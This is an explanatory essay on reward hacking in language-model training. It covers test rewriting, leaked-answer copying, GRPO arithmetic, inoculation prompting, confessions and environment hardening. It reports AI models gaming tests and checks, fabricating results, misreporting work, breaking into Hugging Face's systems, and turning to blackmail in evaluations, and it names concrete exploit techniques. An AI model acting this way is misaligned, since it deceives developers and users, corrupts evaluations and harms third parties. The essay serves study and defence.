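# The direct costs of reward hacking, and which of them remain when the exploit is permitted

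## What reward hacking is, and which of its costs belong to the exploit itself

Reward hacking means earning a high score from a flawed measure without doing the task it is meant to measure. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems in which a program scores what the system does and an algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A score rarely captures exactly what its author wanted, and training tends to reinforce behavior that exploits the difference.

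Researchers knew about reward hacking well before today's language models. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues gathered around 60 cases of it in *Specification gaming* (2020), under that slightly different name. In one case, the designers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over. Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022), in which optimizing an imperfect stand-in for the real goal leads to poor results on the real goal. They call a stand-in "ungameable" if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true score. Across all possible behaviors, including random ones, this holds only when one of the two scores is the same for everything. This result concerns what some possible agent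 could do, and it leaves open whether a particular training run will produce that behavior.

### How a score turns into behavior

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how likely it is to produce any given piece of text. Training changes the weights. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at each task, and each complete attempt is called a rollout.

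*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. The task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine 6, 83, 96 and 10, using each number once, to reach 57. The model receives two files: solution.py, which contains the numbers, the target and an empty slot for the answer, and test.py, which contains a function that checks the answer. The model returns its own versions of both files, and a program runs the test. The model earns a reward of 1 if the test passes and 0 if it fails, plus a small reward for correct formatting.

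The puzzle has an honest solution, 83 − 96/6 − 10 = 57. One of the trained models did not find it and replaced the checking function with one that always returns True. A smaller model calculated that 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175 and changed the target from 57 to 175.

The training algorithm cannot distinguish these answers from a real solution. Khalifa and colleagues used a common algorithm that takes eight rollouts of the same puzzle and compares each score with the group average. Suppose seven honest attempts fail and score 0, while one attempt rewrites the test and scores 1. The average is 1/8, so the attempt that rewrote the test is 7/8 above it and each honest failure is 1/8 below. (The algorithm also rescales these differences, but this doesn't change their signs.) The update therefore makes rewriting the test more likely and the honest attempts a little less likely. If all eight rollouts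 rewrite the test later in training, every score equals the average and the puzzle adds nothing to the update.

Reward hacking also occurs when models are trained on real software. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes a setup in which developers take an old version of a public software project, a description of a bug, and tests that fail on the old version and pass once someone has fixed the bug. The reward comes from running those tests on the model's version. Known exploits include deleting or changing the tests, writing code that recognizes the test inputs, and ending the program early with a success signal. Reinforcement learning optimizes the reward whether or not it matches its author's intent, as *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training teams of AI agents, also notes.

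### Proxy reward, true reward, exploit

The proxy reward is the score the system computes. In the puzzle, it is 1 when test.py passes. The true reward measures whether the model did the intended task, so it is 1 when the expression reaches the original target with the original numbers. Khalifa and colleagues compute the true reward separately and do not use it in training.

An exploit is a way to earn a high score through a flaw in the measure, without doing the task. In the puzzle a rollout uses an exploit exactly when

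proxy reward = 1 and true reward = 0.

Reward hacking is using an exploit to earn reward, in training or in an evaluation. This definition excludes a rollout that solves the puzzle and also rewrites the test, because it would score 1 even without the rewrite. A developer might reasonably worry about that rollout anyway.

The definition works cleanly here because the puzzle was designed for it. For ordinary software, nobody can compute the true reward exactly, and the pair of scores is weaker evidence of an exploit. A program with an honest bug can pass a handful of tests and still be wrong, which gives the same 1 and 0 without any exploit. Khalifa and colleagues saw this in standard programming problems, where one model wrote a sensible general method, left out a step, and still passed the visible tests. They used another language model to separate such mistakes from gaming, and its agreement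 with human judges ranged from moderate to substantial. Figures for reward hacking outside purpose-built experiments therefore include some detection error as well as sampling error.

The hack rate, the share of rollouts that use an exploit, also depends on whether it is calculated over all rollouts or only those that earned any reward. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes an early training run in which models copied leaked reference code in 12.33% of all rollouts on one family of coding tasks, which was 42.84% of the rewarded rollouts.

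### Restoring the weights

Much of the recent research on reward hacking concerns what it does to the model. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a language model on 103 programming problems with faulty tests until it exploited the tests almost every time. They then put it in unrelated situations, including one where it could use blackmail to stop its developers from switching on a monitoring system and another where it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that had learned to hack behaved worse across these evaluations than models that had not.

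A direct cost of reward hacking is a loss that the exploit causes even if it never changes the model's weights. A dispositional cost comes from what training on the exploit makes the model likely to do elsewhere. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* mentions both in its abstract, saying that reward hacking undermines trust in the training process and can also spread into broader misalignment.

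To separate direct costs from dispositional ones, suppose the developer saved a copy of the weights just before the exploit and now loads it. Everything outside the model stays as it is, including the electricity bill, the published test scores, the stored data and the code in other people's projects. Any loss that remains is a direct cost. The tendency to blackmail would be gone, so it was a dispositional cost.

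### The four direct costs

Wasted compute is the most obvious direct cost of reward hacking. The developer pays for every rollout, and one that rewrites the test gives the model no practice at the intended task. Reverting to an earlier checkpoint restores the model, but it doesn't recover the compute or the learning that compute could have produced on a sound task. Catching the exploit early limits the damage but doesn't recover the compute either. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a grading system that sets the reward of each confirmed hack to zero before the update, which keeps training from reinforcing the exploit, but only after the rollout has been produced.

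Inflated capability scores are an even clearer case of a cost that belongs to the exploit itself, because an evaluation normally changes no weights, so there is nothing to restore. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted the model's cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers neither figure a robust measurement. Anyone who had planned around the larger figure would have a problem that changing the model could not fix. Developers face a similar problem during training when they mistake a rising proxy reward for progress.

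Exploits also corrupt the signals that later training uses. Developers often train one model on the answers of a stronger one, commonly keeping only the answers that passed the tests. This filter doesn't remove exploits, because they pass the tests too. Contamination is the presence of exploit-using answers in data that a later training stage learns from. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 puzzle solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2% of those used an exploit. No one had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it occasionally did when it could not find a solution.

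The remaining direct cost falls on users, who receive gamed work or a false claim that the work is complete. A coding agent may write the expected outputs straight into the program or rewrite a project's tests until none fail. *Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a thesis from the University of California, San Diego, describes the result as code that only appears correct. The problem also extends beyond code. The trade publication R&D World quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 as acknowledging "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", though the quoted passage does not include how often this happens. Reverting to an older model does not help a user who has already built on a fabricated result.

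### Two cases that do not sort cleanly

Contaminated data do no harm until a later model trains on them and acquires a disposition from them. In the puzzle experiments, several models that had stayed honest under reinforcement learning began to overwrite the test when they had first trained on o4-mini's answers. Whether this is a direct cost depends on which model's earlier weights are restored. Restoring o4-mini's leaves the contaminated answers in the file, while restoring the later model's removes the disposition and leaves only the wasted compute.

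It seems best to apply the test to the model that used the exploit, which makes contamination a direct cost. Contamination differs from an electricity bill, however, because it harms the later model through learning. A developer can therefore still reduce the harm by changing what that model learns from the answers, or by removing the answers first.

Each piece of gamed work is a direct loss to the person who receives it, but the number of such pieces depends partly on what the model has learned. If a model handles *n* tasks, games a share *p* of them, and each gamed task causes its user an average loss of *c*, the total loss is *n* × *p* × *c*. Training on exploits can raise *p* without changing *c*.

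Two versions of the thought experiment give different answers here, though they agree elsewhere. If the developer restores the weights after a year of deliveries, all the bad code is still in place, so the whole loss looks direct. If the exploits in training had never changed the weights, some of that code would not have been delivered, so that part of the loss looks dispositional. Each answer is partly right, because the loss on each occasion is due to the exploit and the extra occasions are due to the disposition. Some gaming would probably remain even without such training, since a model can first encounter a weak test in a user's own project.

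### What it means to permit an exploit

Declared permission is a few sentences in the model's instructions saying that using the exploit is acceptable. Jose and Stastny gave their model a prompt that described two exploits, and in some runs they added a permission at the end. In one version, they told the model that its only goal was to make the grading script pass, with the task description "serving merely as a guide". In the other, they wrote "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" and explained that this would help the developers understand their training environments.

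Describing an exploit to a model is different from permitting it, and in the experiment the difference affected how misaligned the models became. All the models could read about the exploits. Those that learned to hack without the added permission became broadly misaligned, while those with permission also hacked but scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to hack. The corresponding text in the puzzle experiments is closer to a description. It tells the model that there is a loophole and that the test will pass, but never quite says that using the loophole is all right.

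Developers use permission in a training method called inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes training a model with a prompt that asks for or allows the unwanted behavior, then removing that prompt when people use the model. The explanation in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) is that the prompt ties the behavior to an unusual context, which separates it from ordinary use. In a variant called recontextualization, the model might attempt the puzzle under an instruction not to touch test.py, and the developer would then train on those attempts as if the instruction had allowed it. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic's risk reports describe using inoculation prompting to train its models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, though in reinforcement learning the method protects only partially against reward hacking.

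In all of these cases, the permission comes from the developer, who runs and pays for the training. An evaluator can also permit an exploit by changing the rules of a test. METR counts both exploiting bugs in the test environment and using any strategy the task disallows as cheating, and it believes that the exact wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat. Krakovna and colleagues noted that someone who only wants to know whether a learning algorithm can maximize a given score has no reason to mind the flipped Lego block, while someone who wants stacked blocks does.

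A user can permit an exploit in their own work, and Anthropic covers this case in its document on how it wants Claude to behave. If a user asks Claude to edit code so that the tests stop failing, and Claude cannot find a good general solution, it should tell the user rather than write code that recognizes the tests. The exception is when the user has made clear that such code is acceptable or that passing the tests is the only goal. Otherwise, Claude should assume that the user wants code that works.

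The same document distinguishes the parties on whose behalf Claude acts from third parties, whose interests Claude should weigh but who give it no instructions. These third parties have not permitted the exploit, and the developer, evaluator or user cannot permit it for them. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for the answers to a benchmark during an internal test. OpenAI later deactivated the research prototype involved, a more drastic step than restoring its weights, but Hugging Face still had to investigate the intrusion and repair the damage.

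## The argument: what permission can and cannot cancel

The Hugging Face intrusion is an easy case because the company that was harmed had not given permission. It is harder to explain what goes wrong when the party that gives permission is also the one that is harmed. A developer who tells a model it may rewrite the tests in a training environment owns the environment and pays for the run, and can presumably decide what is acceptable there.

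A model that rewrites the tests against instructions disobeys the developer, and if it presents the result as a solution, it also deceives them. Permission cancels both harms, because the model is then doing something it was allowed to do, and rewritten tests don't fool a developer who expects them. But permission doesn't change the results that are independent of what the developer allowed or expected, such as the hours of computing used, the score a benchmark returned, the answers passed on to the next training stage, or the failing program a customer received.

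The law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others, has a similar separation. Under the rules in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent owes loyalty to the person they act for, the principal, but conduct that would otherwise breach this duty is no breach if the principal agreed to it on fair terms. A client might agree to buy shares that her own broker is selling, for example. If the shares then fall, the broker has not been disloyal, and the client has still lost money. (The rules define agency as a relationship between persons, so for a language model this is only an analogy.)

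The dispositional cost of reward hacking seems to depend on disobedience. On the usual explanation, a model that learns to exploit tests against its developer's wishes also learns to be the kind of model that cheats, and a model with permission does not. This would explain why the permitted models in Jose and Stastny's experiment hacked without becoming broadly misaligned. But it may not be the whole explanation, since *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites work by Riché and Warncke that attributes part of the effect to training under any fixed prompt, whatever the prompt means. The prompt's meaning probably still contributes to the effect, because *Inoculation Prompting* tested four instructions unrelated to reward hacking, and they worked much less well than instructions that encouraged it. The direct costs are the same under either explanation, because neither involves a change in what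 the exploit uses up or leaves behind.

### A group of 16 rollouts

For wasted compute, simple arithmetic is enough to check the argument. The puzzle experiments and Jose and Stastny's both used group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, the algorithm that compares each rollout with its group's average. Groups typically contain 4 to 16 rollouts, according to Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, and the difference from the average is the rollout's advantage:

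advantage = reward of the rollout − mean reward of the group.

If 2 rollouts in a group of 16 solve the task honestly and 14 try and fail, the mean reward is 2/16, or 0.125, so each honest success has an advantage (its reward minus the mean) of 0.875. If 10 of the 14 failures had used an exploit, 12 rollouts would score 1, the mean would rise to 0.75, and each honest success would have an advantage of only 0.25. If all 14 had used the exploit, the mean would be 1 and every rollout would have an advantage of 0.

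| Group of 16 | Mean reward | Honest success | Exploit | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 successes, 14 failures | 0.125 | +0.875 | none | −0.125 |
| 2 successes, 10 exploits, 4 failures | 0.75 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 2 successes, 14 exploits | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

With 10 exploits in the group, the honest solutions still gain, but each exploit gains just as much, and there are five times as many exploits. The four honest failures lose 0.75 each, compared with 0.125 before, even though some of them may have come close to a solution.

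When every rollout in a group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that group, as when all eight puzzle rollouts rewrote the test. Training therefore concentrates on tasks that the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails, which *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes as a natural curriculum. Exploits interfere with that curriculum. A model that solves a task honestly in 2 of 16 rollouts could still learn a lot from it, but if the other 14 use the exploit, the scores are the same as for a task it has mastered, and it learns nothing about the task.

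In practice GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as in the formula in *Train Less, Learn More* (2026). An honest success then has an advantage of about 2.65 in the group without exploits and about 0.58 in the group with ten, a steeper drop than without the scaling. The same paper reports that a substantial part of the computation already goes to groups with zero advantage, because every rollout passes or every rollout fails, so a developer can't measure exploitation by counting those groups.

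This calculation doesn't depend on what the prompt allowed, because the test program determines the rewards and the rewards determine the mean. Permission matters in the next step, when the algorithm multiplies each advantage by the change in the weights that would make that rollout more likely *given its prompt*. If the prompt contains permission, the model learns to rewrite tests when it has permission, which is presumably how inoculation prompting confines the habit. Recontextualization replaces the prompt at this same step. With either method, the honest success in the second group still has an advantage of 0.25, and the advantages in the third group are still zero, so that group contributes nothing to the update.

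Permission can increase the waste by leading more rollouts to use the exploit. Jose and Stastny mention that inoculation can speed up reward hacking, and Khalifa and colleagues found that telling the model to use the loophole held down its true reward early in training. If permission raised the number of exploits from 3 to 10 in a group with 2 honest successes, each honest success would gain 0.25 instead of about 0.69.

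Answers that use an exploit can still be useful training material, though. One experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* trained a model entirely on such answers, and with two of the four permissive prompts it became better at the real task than before training, probably because the answers still taught it code syntax and how to follow instructions. This was supervised training, in which the model imitates every answer and there is no group mean to subtract. So the loss of 100% of the learning in the third group is specific to reinforcement learning that subtracts a group mean, and a developer who trains by imitation might still get some useful learning from these answers.

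### Scores, data and delivered work

Permitting exploits should not lower inflated scores. If an evaluator announces that models may use any trick that passes the test, the same rollouts still produce the same score, which now measures how good the model is at finding some way to pass. Someone may want to know that, but a buyer can't learn from it how long a software project the model can finish. METR's two estimates of that length for GPT-5.6 Sol, one counting exploits as failures and the other as successes, differ by a factor of more than 20. The evaluator can prevent a misunderstanding by publishing the rule next to the score, but the buyer still lacks the measurement they wanted. The score may also rise further, since a model that has been told it may use exploits will probably use them more often.

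During training, a developer who has permitted exploits has good reason to distrust a rising proxy reward. That is better than being surprised later, but the developer still doesn't know how much of the rise reflects real improvement.

For contaminated data, the prediction depends on what the developer does with the permission afterwards. The exploit-using answers stay in the file whatever the prompt allowed, and they replace honest solutions that a later model could have learned from. Attaching the permission to those answers when the later model trains on them may reduce the harm by stopping that model from learning to cheat in general. Collecting answers under a permissive prompt and then removing the prompt before the next stage is harmful, because the file would probably contain more exploits than if nobody had permitted any, and the later model would train on them as normal answers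 to normal requests. In the recontextualization experiments, this contrast between prompts strongly encouraged hacking.

A developer's permission during training doesn't fix code that a model has already delivered to users. In the earlier formula, *n* × *p* × *c*, permission may lower *p*, the share of tasks that the model games, if inoculation works and the developer removes the prompt before release. It doesn't change *c*, the average loss per gamed task.

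A user's own permission can lower *c*. Someone who asks only for the tests to pass gets what they asked for if the model writes the expected outputs into the program. The program still fails on other inputs, but the user knows this and hasn't built anything on it. The knowledge seems to matter more than the permission. If the model falsely reports that it has fixed the underlying bug, a user who allowed the shortcut may rely on that claim and lose as much as one who never allowed it.

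### Whose loss it is

A person can only give up a complaint that belongs to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* explains this with a scheme by the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. Someone who owns a computer has a *claim* that others leave it alone. They also have a *power* to waive that claim, for instance by letting a friend use the computer, and an *immunity*, which means nobody else can waive it for them.

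A developer has this power over its own hardware and training data but not over a user's software project, and the user does not have it over the people who will later depend on that software. Similarly, the American Law Institute's rules make an employer liable when an employee wrongs someone in the course of assigned work. The injured outsider was not a party to any agreement between the employer and the employee.

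The developer bears most of the loss from wasted compute, so its permission comes closest to cancelling that cost. The other direct costs can easily reach people who were never asked. Customers and governments may make plans based on a published benchmark score. Another company may train on a dataset of model answers without knowing that the dataset's creator had allowed exploits.

A blanket permission also leaves unclear how much the developer has agreed to. One of Jose and Stastny's prompts told the model to reward hack whenever it got the opportunity, which covers exploits that the developer has never heard of. In agency law, consent generally counts only if the agent has disclosed the facts that would affect the principal's decision, and only for a specific act or a type of act that one could expect in the ordinary course of the work. A principal can say that they don't want to know the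 details, but a developer who does this gives up the information needed to estimate the cost.

### Whether a permitted exploit is still a hack

One objection to the whole argument is that a permitted exploit is not reward hacking. If the developer has told the model that passing the test is the only goal, a model that rewrites the test has done the intended task. The proxy reward and the true reward are then the same, so by definition there are no costs of reward hacking.

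The definition from Skalse and colleagues depends on the true reward and doesn't mention permission. The objection therefore works only if permission changes the true reward, meaning that the developer now really wants something else. Sometimes it does. For example, a developer can do a separate training run just to find exploits, tell the model to write down each exploit before using it, and then repair the environment before the real run. The exploits are what the developer wanted from the separate run, so the compute that produced them was not wasted.

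Inoculation prompting is different, because the developer removes the permission before release and expects the model to write working code. The reward was a means to that skill. One test of this is whether the developer would have been equally happy to skip training and write down the maximum score. After a run in which nearly every rollout rewrote the tests, the developer has a high score and a model that has learned little about programming, and rewording the prompt will not make it a better programmer.

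Some cases fall in between. One of Jose and Stastny's permissions included a purpose of this kind, to help the developers understand their training environments. If the developers study the exploits, part of the compute went toward that understanding. If nobody reads the rollouts, that compute was wasted, although the permission might protect the model's dispositions equally well.

### Whether patching ends the problem

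A second objection is that the direct costs, though real, are ordinary engineering losses. They come from bugs in test programs and stop once someone fixes the bugs. On this view, only the dispositional cost deserves special attention, because it stays in the model after the repair.

Recent work on automatic repair supports this objection fairly well. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) had one model attack a test program, another patch it, and a third check that honest solutions still passed. The models repeated this until the attacker failed or the budget ran out. One target was KernelBench, where models write fast code for graphics processors. A model could replace the clock function with one that always returned zero, which gave an infinite speedup. Because the score was a ratio, an attacker could also slow down the reference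 program, and one attacker got a measured speedup of more than 93,000 times this way. After the repairs, the success rate of exploits that people had already documented fell from 62% to 0%.

The same method did less well on Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, where the rate for known exploits fell only from 50% to 39%. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) improved on this by also moving the grading into a separate environment that the model cannot edit. When they asked Claude Opus 5 to cheat on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, its success rate fell from 69.9% of attempts to 12.1%. When it could read the test program, the rate fell only from 99.3% to 63.1%. The models were told to cheat, so these figures measure how often cheating is possible, not how often it would happen in ordinary training. Even at 12.1%, though, a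 training process that reinforces whatever scores well could still have many chances to reinforce cheating.

The number of flaws to repair is also large and uncertain. Zhong and colleagues found exploits in 16% of 1,968 tasks, including 13 of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0. Zeng and colleagues, whose team shares several members with Zhong's, found exploits in 47 of those 89. Both papers report 3,632 exploit-using rollouts, so the difference probably comes from how they sorted the same attempts. Patches can also do damage. On KernelBench, the model making the repairs silently blocked a legitimate way of loading compiled code, because the reference solution used to check its patches never used that method.

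Researchers who work on recontextualization argue that nobody knows how to patch some flaws. Models that score answers by predicted human approval probably reward flattery because the human raters liked it, and there is no obvious way to collect ratings without that preference. Relabeling the data would be expensive even where the right labels are clear. Tests reward code that passes them, and a developer can add more tests without ever measuring the code's quality directly. Repair is not hopeless in theory, since Skalse and colleagues also prove that some useful ungameable measures always exist if one considers only a finite set of possible behaviors, but finding one for a real task can still be difficult.

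For coding tasks judged by a program, the objection seems mostly right about the future, and it will probably become more so as automatic repair improves. It is much weaker for rewards that come from human or AI judgment. Developers also have little reason to tell a model it may exploit a flaw they have already fixed. Permission is useful when a flaw is still there, or might be, and in that situation the direct costs are still accumulating.

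### Asking the model to report the flaw

A developer could also permit the exploit on the condition that the model reports it. The developer would then get a description of the flaw along with the exploit.

*Reporting tasks as reward hackable better than inoculation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a detailed version of this idea, which its author says is untested. During training, the model can report a task as hackable and explain how. It backs up the report with two nearly identical bad answers, one of which passes because it uses the exploit. Several AI judges examine the report, and a human confirms it. The model then earns more reward than it would for passing the test, perhaps 110% as much, and the developers fix or withdraw the task. To discourage false reports, they include some tasks they believe are secure and penalize the model for reporting those.

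The 16-rollout group shows a problem with the bonus for reporting the flaw. If 2 rollouts solve the task honestly and earn 1, 10 report the flaw without attempting the task and earn 1.1, and 4 fail, the mean is about 0.81. An honest success then has an advantage of about 0.19, down from 0.25 when the ten used the exploit silently. If all 14 others report the flaw, the mean is about 1.09 and an honest success gets a negative advantage. Training would then push the model away from solving the task until someone repaired or withdrew the task, so the proposal relies on people doing this quickly. Rewarding a report only when it comes with an honest attempt might help, and the post leaves room for that.

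OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) tests a different arrangement. After its main answer, the model writes a separate account of whether it followed its instructions, and that account is rewarded only for honesty. In one experiment, the model had to write sentences with set numbers of words, and the judge was a weaker model that was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after sentences that did not have twelve words. Its true accuracy on the task fell during training, while its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly every failure.

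*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model can solve a hard problem 10% of the time and fool the judge 50% of the time. Cheating on the main answer then earns more reward than trying to solve the problem. In the confession, the model can show how it cheated, which earns more than lying as long as the judge accepts the honest account more than half the time. The model keeps its reward for the exploit even if it confesses, so confession doesn't change the rewards on the main task, and in the group with 10 exploits the honest success still gains 0.25.

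The developer could use the confessions to remove those 10 rollouts from the group. The mean of the remaining 6 would be 1/3, and each honest success would gain about 0.67. The compute used for the 10 would still have been wasted. Removing them would also create a new incentive not to report exploits, since only unreported ones would keep their positive advantage. The reward for honesty would have to outweigh that incentive.

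Reports would reduce the other direct costs more. A developer can delete reported exploits from a dataset before another model trains on it, and an evaluator can mark them as failures. A user who reads that the program only works on the test inputs won't be misled into thinking it is finished, though they still don't have a working program. These benefits depend on the reports being accurate and on someone acting on them. In OpenAI's tests, which it designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke its instructions without admitting it in an average of 4.4% of cases.

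It is also unclear whether a model that learns to report flaws during training will keep doing so in use. If inoculation works by tying a behavior to the prompt that asked for it, a request to report flaws should tie the reporting to that request too, and the reporting may fade when the developer removes it. The Alignment Forum post acknowledges this and predicts that the habit will carry over only in part. A developer might instead collect rollouts with the request in the prompt and then train on them without it, so that the model learns to report flaws unasked. OpenAI's method avoids the problem because a separate message can ask for a confession after any answer, including answers to customers, but someone has to send that message and read the reply. Even then, as Barak and colleagues point out, a model may answer the questions it receives honestly and leave out a problem that nobody asked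 about.

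## Reports from training runs: exploited environments and wasted compute

In a real training run, the developer sees the rewards but has to search the rollouts for exploits. *Maco-RL* describes what one such search found. A team from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei trained a model with 27 billion parameters on several kinds of work at once. In one of these, CodeWorld, the model had to add a feature to an existing software project from a written specification. It normally earned a reward of 1 if every required test passed and 0 otherwise.

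Some of the CodeWorld environments still contained the finished code in build folders, duplicate copies of the source, packaged releases and package manager caches. In one early run, these leaks led to hacking in 12.33% of all CodeWorld rollouts and 42.84% of the rewarded ones.

Together, the two figures limit how much honest success there can have been. If *R* is the share of rollouts that earned a reward, then rewarded copies made up 0.4284 × *R* of all rollouts. They can't outnumber the copies, so

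0.4284 × *R* ≤ 0.1233, which gives *R* ≤ 0.288.

At most about 29% of the rollouts earned a reward, and at most about 16% earned one without copying. The true figures may be lower because some copies may have failed their tests. On a similar benchmark, a model had to repair import errors after copying the code. If a fifth of the copies had failed, the figures would be about 23% and 13%, respectively. The team may also have missed copying in some of the rollouts counted as honest.

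Copying occurred in about one in eight rollouts but accounted for more than two in five successes, which are what training reinforces. Maco-RL uses groups of eight rollouts and an algorithm called RLOO, which compares each reward with the average of the other seven. As with GRPO, a successful copy is reinforced exactly as much as an honest success in the same group.

The problem is worse on harder tasks. When the team first had a related model try each CodeWorld task eight times, it never solved 83% of them. Eight honest failures produce no update, but if one of the eight rollouts copies the answer, that rollout has an advantage of 1, and training makes only copying more likely.

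The exploit can also direct more compute to the tasks where it works. Maco-RL's task sampler gives 60% of its budget to tasks that the model sometimes solves, and it favors those with about two successes in eight. This makes sense when the successes are real, but a task that the model passes twice in eight attempts by copying would get the same high priority.

The team removed the build folders, the installed and duplicate copies of the code, and the parts of each project's version history that contained the fix. It also isolated the test files and restored them before grading. It doesn't give a hack rate after these repairs. In the main experiment, training raised the model's average across five benchmarks from 43.6 to 60.1, but the share of tests passed on FeatureBench, the benchmark closest to CodeWorld, rose only from 37.9% to 39.9%, well within the margin of error. These results don't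 show how much closing the leaks helped.

### Restarts after a lenient grader

The same project had to restart training three times, for a different reason. Another of its environments, Claw-Anything, covers office work such as email and calendars, and a language model does part of the grading. The grader was too lenient about malformed tool calls, commands the software rejects because the model wrote them in the wrong format. One rollout earned the full reward even though the software rejected 90 of its calls over 144 turns. Two updates later, rejected calls appeared in every Claw-Anything rollout that training used, and the reward collapsed.

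| Trouble at update | Restarted from | Updates discarded | Change before restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 70 | 27 | Deduct 0.1 for each malformed call |
| 146 | 130 | 16 | Allow half as much text and 50 turns instead of 150 |
| 187 | 170 | 17 | End the rollout with zero reward at the first malformed call |

Training then stayed stable up to update 270. To get there, the team computed about 330 updates and discarded 60 of them, or 18%. At 256 rollouts per update, the discarded updates used roughly 15,000 rollouts. They also contained learning from software and terminal tasks, which did not involve the grader.

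It isn't clear that this was reward hacking. The rollout with 90 rejected calls had dozens of other turns in which it may have finished its task. The restarts are still useful evidence of what is lost by going back to an earlier checkpoint when a reward turns out to be faulty. The team does not mention any restart caused by the copied code.

### An audit of the environments themselves

An auditor can also attack an environment before anyone trains on it. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) does this mainly with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from public software projects. Developers use it mostly as a benchmark, but many training environments have the same form. Rajan took the first 50 tasks in the dataset and dropped one whose official fix didn't work in the test setup. The remaining 49 are not a random sample, and they all come from two of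 the dataset's twelve projects.

The attacker was Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model. It received the bug description, the tests that a fix must pass and the first 30 lines of the official fix, and it proposed up to three patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan ran the patches and discarded any that reproduced the official fix. For the others, a second model wrote a short program that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. A patch counted as an exploit if any of its results differed from those of the official fix. One exploit checked whether a specific test was calling it and, if so, behaved differently.

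A different result isn't always a wrong one, because a bug can have several valid fixes. Rajan therefore also counted only the differences on inputs that the bug description mentions. Both shares depend heavily on the attacker:

| Attacker | Tasks with any difference | Tasks with a difference on a described input |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
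| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the official fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last row is closest to ordinary training, where a model doesn't normally see part of the answer, but the attacker was still told to cheat. The first version of the audit, in June 2026, put the Sonnet 4 figure at 28.6%. Rajan lowered it after finding that the attacker had passed three of the 14 tasks counted as exploitable only by submitting the official fix, which isn't an exploit.

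Rajan came closer to measuring exploits in training by checking answers that had already passed. The developers of SWE-smith, a set of coding tasks, had trained a coding model on 5,016 rollouts selected because their patches passed the tests. Rajan examined 873 whose patches differed from the official fix. Of these, 19.4% gave a different result on an input that the bug description mentions, and a language model judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. With a second model's review, the share judged wrong was 6.4% if both models had to agree and 10.5% if either was enough. No person checked the labels. The 873 also exclude patches identical to the official fix, so the share among all rewarded answers would be slightly lower.

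The same method found that 5.4% of fixes were wrong in a second training set, R2E-Gym, and 2.3% in a broader sample from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces. These rates may include honest mistakes as well as hacks. One patch in the SWE-smith data recognized the test's random seeds and looked up the answers in a table, which is clearly an exploit. Another patch loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have loaded, which could be unintentional.

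All of these shares are far below the 42.84% of rewarded rollouts in CodeWorld, but the flaws are different. A model facing a weak test still has to write something that passes, whereas it only has to find a leaked answer, which is probably much easier on hard tasks. Search methods for leaks and for wrong fixes also miss different things, so a developer shouldn't average the two kinds of figure.

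### Accounts with fewer numbers

*Coding or Cheating?* reports an experiment from outside the companies. Its author gave frontier models hard coding problems in an environment where the answer could not leak, but nearly every model still tried to recover it, mostly on the hardest problems. The models searched the project's history for the fix, then the version-control system's data files, and then the rest of the disk for newer copies of the code. The author concludes that the models learned to do this in training environments that leaked answers.

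Maco-RL makes this more believable, since its models used the same kinds of leak and earned rewards for it. But behavior after training is still indirect evidence about what happened during training. A capable model might search the disk because people do so when they are stuck, or because it has read about doing so. Even if the explanation is right, we still wouldn't know how many rollouts any developer lost.

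Developers of commercial models discuss the problem, but usually without figures. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview about the coding model Composer 2, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks says that "RL is really good at encouraging cheating." Federico Cassano, who led the research at Cursor, which makes Composer, describes a model that recognizes a simulated environment and tries tricks to get a better reward.

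Cursor also trains on real use. AI Beat's *the agent learns to dodge* (2026) reports that Cursor gives users new versions of the model, turns their interactions into rewards and completes a training cycle in about five hours. Reward hacking is a problem here too, but the rollouts are sessions that users wanted anyway, so an exploit wastes less of the developer's compute and more of the user's time. The short cycle limits how many bad updates accumulate before somebody notices, but each new version also reaches users quickly.

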